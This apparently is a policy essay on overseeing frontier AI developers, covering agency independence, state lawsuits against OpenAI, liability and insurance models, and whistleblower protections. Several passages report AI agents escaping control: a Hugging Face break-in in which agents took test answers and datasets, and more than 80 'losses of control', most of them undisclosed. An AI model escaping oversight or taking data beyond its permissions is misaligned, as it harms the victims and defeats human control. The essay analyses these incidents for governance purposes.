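The office that wants to use a model should not also decide whether the model is safe. Congress learned this from the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 Congress split it up and gave safety regulation to a separate commission. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the government split up the agency that had both collected revenue from offshore drilling and policed its safety. An AI safety agency inside the Pentagon would have the same conflict. One inside the Commerce Department has a milder conflict, since the department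 also exists to help American companies sell things.

It is less clear whether there should be one safety agency or several. If each of two independent agencies would miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time, both would miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But if each also wrongly blocked 5 per cent of safe models, a developer that needed approval from both would have nearly 10 per cent of its safe models blocked. Two agencies can also blame each other for a disaster, so officials fear less for their reputations and have less reason to be careful. It might work better for one agency to decide and a second to publish its own tests, which would make political or lazy decisions easier to spot.

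Officials need some discretion because legislators can't foresee every danger when they write a statute. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes one of the bills that would let officials halt models. Power over a single company is the kind most open to abuse, so Congress could let an agency set general standards fairly freely but require more from it before it acts against one developer. The agency would have to show how that developer's model differs from its rivals' and explain why milder measures would not be enough. The Pentagon would probably have failed both tests, because it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models and left no record of any milder measures it had considered.

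Secure funding would free the center from depending on the goodwill of the companies it tests. A levy on large developers, like the one New York plans, could provide the money, but it should be a fixed charge that doesn't depend on how quickly or favourably the center reports. Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992 in return for faster reviews with deadlines. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their analysis. Even guaranteed money wouldn't fully protect the center. The consumer finance bureau, Callander's model agency, didn't rely on Congress for its annual budget, but its acting director still halted its work.

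Pay is a harder problem, because no government will match what a leading AI company offers. Congress lets the SEC pay more than the ordinary civil service scale, and could do the same for people who test AI models. Congress could also bar them from joining a company whose models they had personally tested in the previous year or two. A longer ban on all industry jobs would do more harm than good, since hardly anyone with the right skills would apply, and the SEC evidence suggests that ambitious officials can be the toughest.

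Publishing decisions is inexpensive and helps with most of these problems. It gives testers something to show a future employer and customers a record to react to, and it lets outsiders compare how the agency treated two similar companies. Some results must stay secret because they would help an attacker. Congress could require the center to publish a summary of each test within, say, 60 days of a model's release, and to tell the relevant committees what it left out and why. Officials who wanted to suppress a report would then have to break the law or explain themselves to Congress, whereas in June 2026 they only had to tell the center to stop.

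## Lawsuits, liability and insurance as enforcement by interested parties

Courts can act against an AI developer when a safety agency does nothing, if somebody has a reason to sue. Victims want compensation, their lawyers want a share of it, and most state attorneys general have to win elections. In 2026 ten American states sued OpenAI, nine of them mainly over what ChatGPT says to its users and one over the July break-in at Hugging Face.

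### Ten states against OpenAI

Florida sued first, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged suicides, helped mass shooters and collected data from young children. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, and it names Sam Altman as a defendant. Florida wants up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, plus punitive damages. The case spent part of the summer in federal court until a judge returned it to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Later in September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction against the company, relying partly on a two-day-old Axios report about tens of thousands of undisclosed incidents (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026).

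Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. They accuse OpenAI of building a chatbot that flatters users, feeds delusions and gives dangerous medical advice, and of lying about its safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states modeled their suits on a consumer-protection case in which New Mexico won $942 million from Meta.

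California's suit of 16 November is the only one that centres on the break-in. The state's Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and then tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told the public about only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators.

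The penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. California's unfair competition law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the suit names two. If each of the 80 incidents is one violation, the maximum total is $400,000. If each misled user is one violation and OpenAI misled a million users, it is $5 billion. California also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices and change how it works.

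The other claim, public nuisance, is an old remedy for interfering with rights that a whole community shares, for example by blocking a public road. Courts disagree about how broadly it applies. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against an opioid maker in 2021, but California's courts accepted a nuisance claim against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019.

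OpenAI's spokesman said California was singling the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow replies that free speech doesn't protect the company's conduct. None of the ten state cases had reached trial by early December.

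### What a lawsuit is worth to the people who bring it

The eight states sued three weeks before the November election, in which six of them were electing an attorney general. But about 30 of the 50 states were doing the same, so chance alone would have produced a similar share. California waited until after the election to sue, which an attorney general who only wanted votes would not have done. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, did publicise the case in his newsletter within a week, The News International reported in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

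Private law firms supply much of the initiative. Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025) describes firms pitching ready-made cases to attorneys general at conferences, then working for a share of whatever the state wins. One firm typically takes 20 per cent. Nebraska's attorney general says his consumer team has six or seven lawyers, so he could hardly fight a big technology company without such help. In April, three months before the break-in, the Iowa Attorney General asked permission in *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026) to hire a firm on these terms to investigate OpenAI.

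A law firm that received a fifth of an award like New Mexico's would earn about $188 million. If it had a one in four chance of winning, it could spend $47 million on the case and expect to break even. By comparison, the federal center that tests AI models has a total budget of $10 million a year.

This is why liability appeals to public choice analysts. Enforcement doesn't depend on a single agency, so a company that has won over the White House can still be sued by 50 attorneys general and by its victims. The states also have different interests. In October 2025 Bonta accepted OpenAI's corporate restructuring after winning concessions, including a commitment to stay in California (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). A state that bargains to keep a company has a reason to go easy on it that a state like Iowa doesn't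 have. The prospect of paying for harm also gives a company a reason to act on what it knows about its own risks. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, pointed out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that this is often more than a regulator knows.

However, a lawyer paid a percentage of the settlement wants money more than reform. A law firm could earn up to $371 million from Texas's privacy settlement with Google, even though Bloomberg Government notes that the settlement did not require Google to change its practices. Of the demands in the October suits, the restriction on self-improving models matters most for catastrophic risk, but it is also the one the lawyers could most easily trade away, because an injunction earns them no percentage fee.

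### Which dangers reach a courtroom

Lawsuits follow publicity and visible victims more closely than risk. In August the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman that the break-in showed an imminent risk to the public. Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed that letter, yet they built their cases around chatbots and children. That choice makes sense for a lawyer, because a jury in Iowa will care more about an Iowan teenager than about the test answers and five customer datasets that the agents took from a company most jurors have never heard of.

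Victims also cannot sue until someone has harmed them. State officials can ask for an injunction earlier, as Florida and California have, but they first need to know about the danger.

Causation is even harder to prove. Suppose an AI model raises the yearly chance of a successful biological attack from 2 to 3 per cent. Over many years, a third of the attacks would not have happened without the model, so the chance that it made the difference in any one attack is one in three. A civil court usually requires more than one in two. Every victim would therefore lose in court, and the developer would pay nothing, even for the attacks that would not have happened without its model.

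### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Even victims who prove their case can collect only what the company has. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets does work that carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $200 million, so it will spend no more than that on prevention. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses this problem.

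Let *x* be spending on prevention, *p*(*x*) the chance of disaster that remains, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*H* is as small as possible. When *A* is less than *H*, the company instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*A*

The table gives the developer three invented options.

| Spent on prevention | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected liability | Total cost to society | Total cost to developer |
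|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $1,000m | $200m | $1,000m | $200m |
| $100m | 0.4% | $400m | $80m | $500m | $180m |
| $300m | 0.1% | $100m | $20m | $400m | $320m |

Society would like the developer to spend $300 million, but the developer does best by spending $100 million.

OpenAI could be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, even though Florida's complaint values it at more than $850 billion. Investors value it so highly because they expect large profits later, and a disaster that led governments to shut down its models would destroy much of that value just as the victims came to collect. Lawsuits would also be useless after the very worst disasters, because nobody would be left to bring them.

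### Punishing near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed making AI companies pay for catastrophic risk while they are still solvent in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster.

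If *q* is the chance that the same conduct causes a small accident, the extra award that makes the developer bear the whole risk is

*D* = *p* × (*H* − *A*) / *q*

In the example, *p* is 1 per cent and *H* − *A* is $80 billion. If *q* is 40 per cent, *D* is $2 billion, which the developer can afford. The developer will now spend $300 million, as long as its precautions reduce small and large accidents in the same proportion.

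The break-in at Hugging Face is close to the kind of case Weil had in mind, because the agents did little damage but more capable successors might be far more dangerous. But a jury would have to estimate *p*, the chance of catastrophe. A juror who thought it was 0.01 per cent would award $20 million, and one who thought it was 10 per cent would award $20 billion, which is everything the developer owns.

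American courts might not allow such awards either. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the small accident did $5 million of damage, a $2 billion award would be 400 times the compensation. The Court had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm, but in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the case. A legislature could probably avoid some of these problems by writing the penalty into a statute.

 

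The prospect of a $2 billion award would also give companies more reason to hide near misses. California alleges that OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of the incidents it later admitted, when far less money was at stake. Weil's scheme would therefore need a duty to report near misses, and the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed the award for admitting it.

### Insurers as inspectors

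Compulsory insurance would add a payer richer than the developer. Suppose the law required cover for the full $100 billion. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is, the premium falls from about $1 billion with no precautions to $100 million with the best ones, so the developer chooses the best ones. If the insurer can't see this, it charges the same premium regardless of precautions, and the developer saves money by taking none. The chance of disaster is then 1 per cent, up from 0.4 per cent without insurance. Shavell also concluded that compulsory cover can make things worse when insurers can't observe care.

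There is good evidence that insurers can inspect well. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011). When Michigan closed a public fund that had paid for clean-ups and left tank owners to buy private insurance priced by risk, the frequency of leaks fell by more than 20 per cent. Insurers, unlike most officials, lose their own money when they misjudge a client, and they can raise prices without holding a hearing.

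Other insurers have been poor inspectors. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed buyers and sellers of liability insurance for company directors and found that the insurers did little to monitor their clients. Insurers may even prefer not to know about their clients' failings. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, reports that lawyers managing the response to a hack often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because victims could use the report in court.

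Fuel tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn what prevents leaks, but nobody has such data on AI catastrophes. In 2026 many insurers were becoming less willing to cover even much smaller AI risks. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, began offering them wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of management and professional cover. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses caused at once by one faulty AI agent.

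Specialists were selling some cover. Armilla, with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, insured businesses against AI tools that performed badly, and a startup called AIUC combined insurance for AI agents with audits. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. An insurer that owes at most $300 million expects to lose only $3 million from a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster, so it has more reason to look for the small accidents that produce most of its claims than for the causes of such a disaster.

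### A legal defence for certified developers

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, offered developers protection in return for outside checks. In an early version, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have given the developer a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The bill did not become law that year. Dean Ball's plan for private governance proposes a similar exchange.

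Supporters of certification can fairly argue that nobody yet knows what a court will consider reasonable care in training a frontier model. With a certificate, a developer would know in advance, which is more useful than finding out from a verdict five years after an accident.

But developers will refuse a voluntary safe harbour that requires them to spend more than they would otherwise spend on prevention and damages combined. Without a certificate, the developer in the table spends $100 million on prevention and expects to pay $80 million in damages. If a certificate removed all its liability, it would spend up to $180 million to get one, so it would refuse a certifier that required $300 million. A certifier that required $150 million might still make everyone safer, but one that required only $50 million would attract every developer and leave the public worse off, since victims could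 no longer sue. Certifiers that depend on developers' fees have a reason to require less.

The state could improve the bargain by making certification compulsory, or by protecting certified developers only from punitive damages. Either way, victims should keep the right to see the developer's documents, because these might show that the certificate was undeserved.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress faced most of these questions with nuclear power in the 1950s. Reactor makers would not risk their companies on an accident that no insurer would fully cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the $60 million of private insurance then available and promised another $500 million from the government. It capped liability at the combined $560 million, though a government study that year had estimated that a bad accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage.

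The modern version has two layers. Each site carries $500 million of insurance from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of all 95 or so American reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, whoever caused it. Together the layers provide about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing above that, and Congress has promised only to consider further action. In a serious accident, operators give up many of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The Three Mile Island accident cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer. Japan's Fukushima disaster has cost well over $100 billion.

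Critics call the cap on nuclear operators' accident liability a subsidy because the public carries the risk above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. The estimates differ so much largely because nobody knows how likely a very bad accident is, which is an even bigger problem for AI.

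A liability cap costs victims nothing if the company could never have paid more. Victims of a utility with $10 billion in assets recover more from a $16 billion fund than by bankrupting the utility. But if a developer is worth $850 billion, a $16 billion cap could protect hundreds of billions of dollars that victims might otherwise recover.

The shared second layer is the better idea to copy. Suppose five AI developers each had to pay up to $20 billion after a disaster caused by any of them, which would cover the whole $100 billion. If one careless developer had a 1 percent chance of causing such a disaster, it would still face an expected loss of $200 million, but so would each of the other four, and together they would bear the full $1 billion. Each would have a reason to pay for inspections of its rivals and report the findings. Each might also exaggerate the dangers its rivals pose, so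 the inspectors would have to be independent of all five.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout draws on the nuclear precedent to recommend that frontier developers bear strict but limited liability for the worst AI accidents and be required to carry insurance.

### Who would lobby for each version

| Proposal | Likely supporters | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|
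| Punitive damages for near misses | Trial lawyers, safety groups | Developers, insurers, business associations |
| Compulsory insurance | Specialist insurers and brokers, perhaps the richest developers | Startups, and insurers that would have to cover a risk they can't price |
| Safe harbour for certified developers | Developers, certifiers | Trial lawyers, victims' groups |
| Liability cap with a shared fund | Developers with the most to lose, their investors | Trial lawyers, developers that think they are safer than their rivals |

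Liability is unusual among safety proposals because trial lawyers have a financial interest in supporting it. Future victims of AI are a latent group in Olson's sense, too scattered to organise, but the lawyers who hope to represent them already have associations, lobbyists and campaign money. These lawyers helped to defeat many earlier attempts to limit lawsuits. Their interests differ from the public's because they earn nothing when an accident is prevented, so they will probably fight much harder for large damages than for inspections.

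Compulsory insurance could also become a barrier to entry if every developer paid the same premium. Basing premiums on how dangerous each company's models are would mostly avoid this.

Developers would prefer a liability cap to the shared fund that should come with it, and they may try to get the cap alone. The nuclear industry had its cap from 1957, but Congress did not create the shared fund until 1975. For those 18 years, taxpayers would have had to help pay for a major reactor accident.

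## Company insiders: dismissed researchers, employee letters and Anthropic's trust

An AI developer's own staff usually learn about a dangerous model before auditors, officials and lawyers do, so they could be the earliest check on a company that breaks its safety promises. But the company pays them, often partly in shares, and can dismiss them. Some still spoke up or quit in 2026.

### Exit and voice

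The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who think an organisation is going wrong can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). A complaint carries more weight from somebody who might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman thought Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks.

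Unlike a customer who stops buying a bad car, a researcher who resigns is still exposed to any catastrophe her former employer causes. Hirschman noticed that this can keep people in their jobs, because someone who believes her presence prevents something worse will find it harder to resign as things deteriorate.

Speaking up is a collective action problem. Suppose a warning would get a dangerous fault fixed, and the fix is worth $20,000 to each of a company's 5,000 employees. Whoever gives the warning loses her job and $3 million in pay and shares. The staff would gain $100 million in total, but no selfish employee would give up $3 million to gain $20,000.

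### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni at the start of October. This was two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which promised outside audits (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable by the people who monitor them. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe.

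OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. OpenAI did not describe what the three had done.

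In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The letter says Wang accidentally opened an executive's email through access she had already asked IT to remove, and reported it within minutes. All three denied being the source of a recent press leak. Balesni says he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

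Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. The company has a fair reason to be strict, because it can't show unreleased models to evaluators if staff decide for themselves which secrets to share. It may also have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public. But whichever account is right, an employee who can't tell why three people were dismissed will probably say less to evaluators than the rules allow. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if the dismissals were justified.

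### Why more than 1,100 people signed one letter

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). It later had 1,171, of which 394 came from OpenAI by the dismissed researchers' count.

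A joint letter lowers the risk to each signer because a company can't easily dismiss hundreds of people. If it would dismiss at most five, a lone critic is sure to lose her $3 million, but one of 394 signers has a 1.3 per cent chance of losing it, an average loss of about $38,000. A purely selfish employee still wouldn't sign, since the letter would do nearly as well without her. But for an employee moved by conscience, signing costs about one-eightieth as much on average as speaking out alone, so many more people will be willing to do it.

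The signers of this letter probably took even less risk than that. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Employees had little reason to fear punishment for agreeing with their bosses. The signers also addressed their request to the government, and asked only for the means to slow down.

A letter that asks employers to give something up attracts fewer names. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for stronger whistleblower protection, six of them anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems. AI had become much more alarming by 2026, so the comparison between the two letters is imperfect, but we would expect this difference if people sign more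 readily when they have less to lose.

The 2026 letter may still have mattered, because it showed employees what their colleagues thought. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that AI companies may need to coordinate. Employees who privately favour slowing down may all stay silent if each thinks she is alone. Seven weeks after the letter, several of the companies' leaders publicly backed a slowdown, though by then the Hugging Face attack had given them another reason.

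Employees who want to make a riskier demand could ask an outside group to hold their signatures and publish none until, say, 300 people had signed, so that nobody would have to be the first to sign publicly.

### Leaving loudly

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. His post on X had more than 115 million views within days. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but criticised both companies.

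Anthropic's defenders can quote Coxon, who told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would start cutting corners. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. But Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, and Amodei still opposes a full pause.

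A month later, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. In *Bengio* (2026), he concedes that insiders have more information and resources than anyone outside, but argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough. He wants them to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that stays under human control. He gains if they take his advice, but he also offers them another job in the same field, which many protesters lack.

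The strongest reason to ignore him is that a less careful person might take the job. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel caught between that danger and the danger of contributing to enormous harm themselves. Coxon also described a kind of fatalism, in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. Both responses fit Hirschman's account of why people stay in organisations they object to.

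Departures can silence the people who remain. A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which people act only once enough others have, shows how. Suppose a company has 100 employees with doubts. The first will speak up whatever happens, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. All 100 end up speaking. If the second quietly resigns beforehand, the first speaks and nobody follows, because the third is waiting for two people to speak.

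If the second employee instead resigns with a public warning, the third has heard two people speak and speaks too, and the rest follow. Coxon's resignation seems to have worked this way, at least briefly. Hubinger answered him in public, and Benton, who had left two weeks earlier to join METR, wrote that it made him want to say more. Benton's move combined exit with voice, since he left a company to help inspect it and others.

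The longer-term effect could still be bad, because Bengio's appeal is most likely to persuade the people whose objections matter most inside a company. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle at technology companies in which managers lose interest in a safety or ethics team, its idealists speak out, and the company dissolves the team while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The case for leaving is therefore strongest for people who can no longer change anything where they are, or who know something the public should hear.

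### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has also tried to protect its mission by limiting what shareholders can do. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Its stock has five classes and the public can buy only one, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

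| | Main power | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| **Long-Term Benefit Trust** | Elects a majority of the board | Trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock |
| **Seven co-founders** | One jointly held share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else | Large, though each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity |
| **Employees** | Can join with the founders to overrule the trust | Often a large part of their pay |
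| **Public shareholders** | Very little | Their whole investment |

The founders keep their 50.1 per cent even if they give their other shares away. They lose it if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the special share. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trust would then run Anthropic, and that the trust looks more like a sound governance body than an AI safety body.

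Trustees without stock have no financial reason to put profit first, but they also have none to work hard or challenge the company. They depend on the company for most of what they know about its models. Concern for their reputations gives them some incentive, as it does for FDA officials, but only if outsiders can see what the trustees decided.

The trust's power has no end date, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can amend it without the trust's agreement, as Anthropic said when it described the arrangement in 2023. If, hypothetically, an amendment needed two-thirds of all votes and the founders' share counted in full, the founders would need only a third of the remaining votes. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' help.

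That makes the employees important, and their pay depends on the share price. If directors chosen by the trust delayed a model and the price fell by 10 per cent, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000. She might still vote to support the delay, because if her vote had a one in a thousand chance of deciding the matter, it would cost her $500 on average. Employees may therefore be more willing to vote for a delay than to choose one if the decision were theirs alone.

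Going public will also let employees sell their shares on the open market, and someone who has sold can afford to resign or speak out. But everybody who still owns shares will see each day, in the share price, what investors think of the company's decisions. Public investors can't outvote the founders, but they can refuse to supply more money. That matters because Anthropic has, by Mowshowitz's figures, $131 billion in cash and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power.

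Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. In Delaware, where it is registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they normally need to own 2 per cent of the shares. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough. A modest charity could afford that, though courts usually give directors wide discretion.

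### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's history suggests what might happen if Anthropic's trust tried to use its power. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return and threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft's chief executive negotiated the return amid fears that OpenAI would split, and Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped to remove Altman, apologised.

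Self-interest explains much of why employees signed the letter. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal threatened the sale. But the board had also explained its decision badly, so an employee with no shares might have signed too. The letter was probably the most successful use of voice in the industry's history, because the threat to leave was believable, and employees used it against the board that was supposed to protect the mission.

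Anthropic's trust faces the same limit. It can choose directors who would dismiss Amodei, but it can't make researchers stay and work for his successor. Its best chance of keeping them would be to explain its reasons early and convince the staff.

Legal control still matters enough for people to fight over it. Fortune reported that when OpenAI planned to restructure, former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in charge. Under the restructuring of October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors but held only about a quarter of its shares.

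### What self-interest can't explain

These cases are the hardest to reconcile with the assumption that people pursue their own wealth. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise never to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he didn't know it would when he refused. Coxon gave up shares by not waiting two months. The three dismissed researchers are weaker evidence because they didn't choose to lose their jobs and say they thought they were following the rules.

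Critics do gain fame and job offers, and a person who already has a few million dollars values the next million less, but neither fully explains why Coxon left early. He could have had both the fame and the shares by waiting until November to resign. Leaving early did make him more convincing, as he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But someone who gives up shares to be believed wants something other than money, and the theory predicts nothing if self-interest is defined broadly enough to include that.

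The narrow theory does better at explaining how most people behave. Mills notes that researchers who had resigned from other companies over safety did so after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested. One could test this by checking whether such resignations cluster just after vesting dates. If they do, money affects the timing of resignations by people of conscience, even if it doesn't determine whether they resign.

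It takes only one employee to reveal a secret, so a prediction can be right about most employees and still be wrong about whether the secret gets out. The table shows the chance that at least one employee discloses a danger, assuming each decides independently.

| Employees who know | If 1 per cent would disclose it | If 5 per cent would |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 500 | 99% | Nearly 100% |

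The true chances of disclosure are probably lower, because each employee may wait for a colleague to speak up. A company can also reduce the chances by telling fewer people, so it is worrying when developers keep their strongest models secret from most of their staff. Legal protection helps most in the middle of the table, where a small rise in willingness makes disclosure likely.

### Making disclosure cheaper

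A law against retaliation reduces what a whistleblower can lose, but only if it covers both the whistleblower and the report. SB 53's special protection covers only some safety staff, and only when they report to officials or to certain people within the company. It does not protect an employee who tells an outside evaluator too much. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect people who report serious AI dangers even if no law has been broken.

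Company policies are less reliable than statutes. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) that OpenAI had the most comprehensive policy of any frontier company. The policy covers safety concerns and forbids retaliation. The dismissals came about eight months later. OpenAI says they weren't retaliation, but the company itself decides whether that is true under its own policy, whereas a court would decide under a statute.

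Governments can pay whistleblowers as well as protect them. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report violations of securities law between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. If a listed AI company told investors that its safeguards worked while its engineers knew otherwise, an engineer who reported this could receive at least $20 million of a $200 million penalty. The reward would give even a selfish employee a reason to speak, though only about lies to investors.

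Limiting non-disparagement agreements would remove the largest cost of speaking out after leaving. From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Someone with $2 million in shares could lose them all over a single critical remark. OpenAI dropped the threat in May 2024 after the terms became public. A law should make such promises unenforceable where they concern safety, because a company that has dropped them voluntarily can bring them back. The law could still let companies protect real trade secrets.

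Direct lines to auditors may be the most useful protection, because an employee can explain a danger to an expert without going to the press. OpenAI took a step towards this on 16 November, when it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

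*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, and Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But asking OpenAI to confirm a statement could expose the whistleblower who made it, particularly if only five people knew.

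A better arrangement would let any employee answer an approved assessor's questions in confidence, and let the assessor look for documents or test results that confirm the employee's account before approaching the company. The company could list the few off-limits subjects in advance, such as customers' data. Korbak and Balesni would then have known which conversations could get them fired, and OpenAI could have named any rule they broke.
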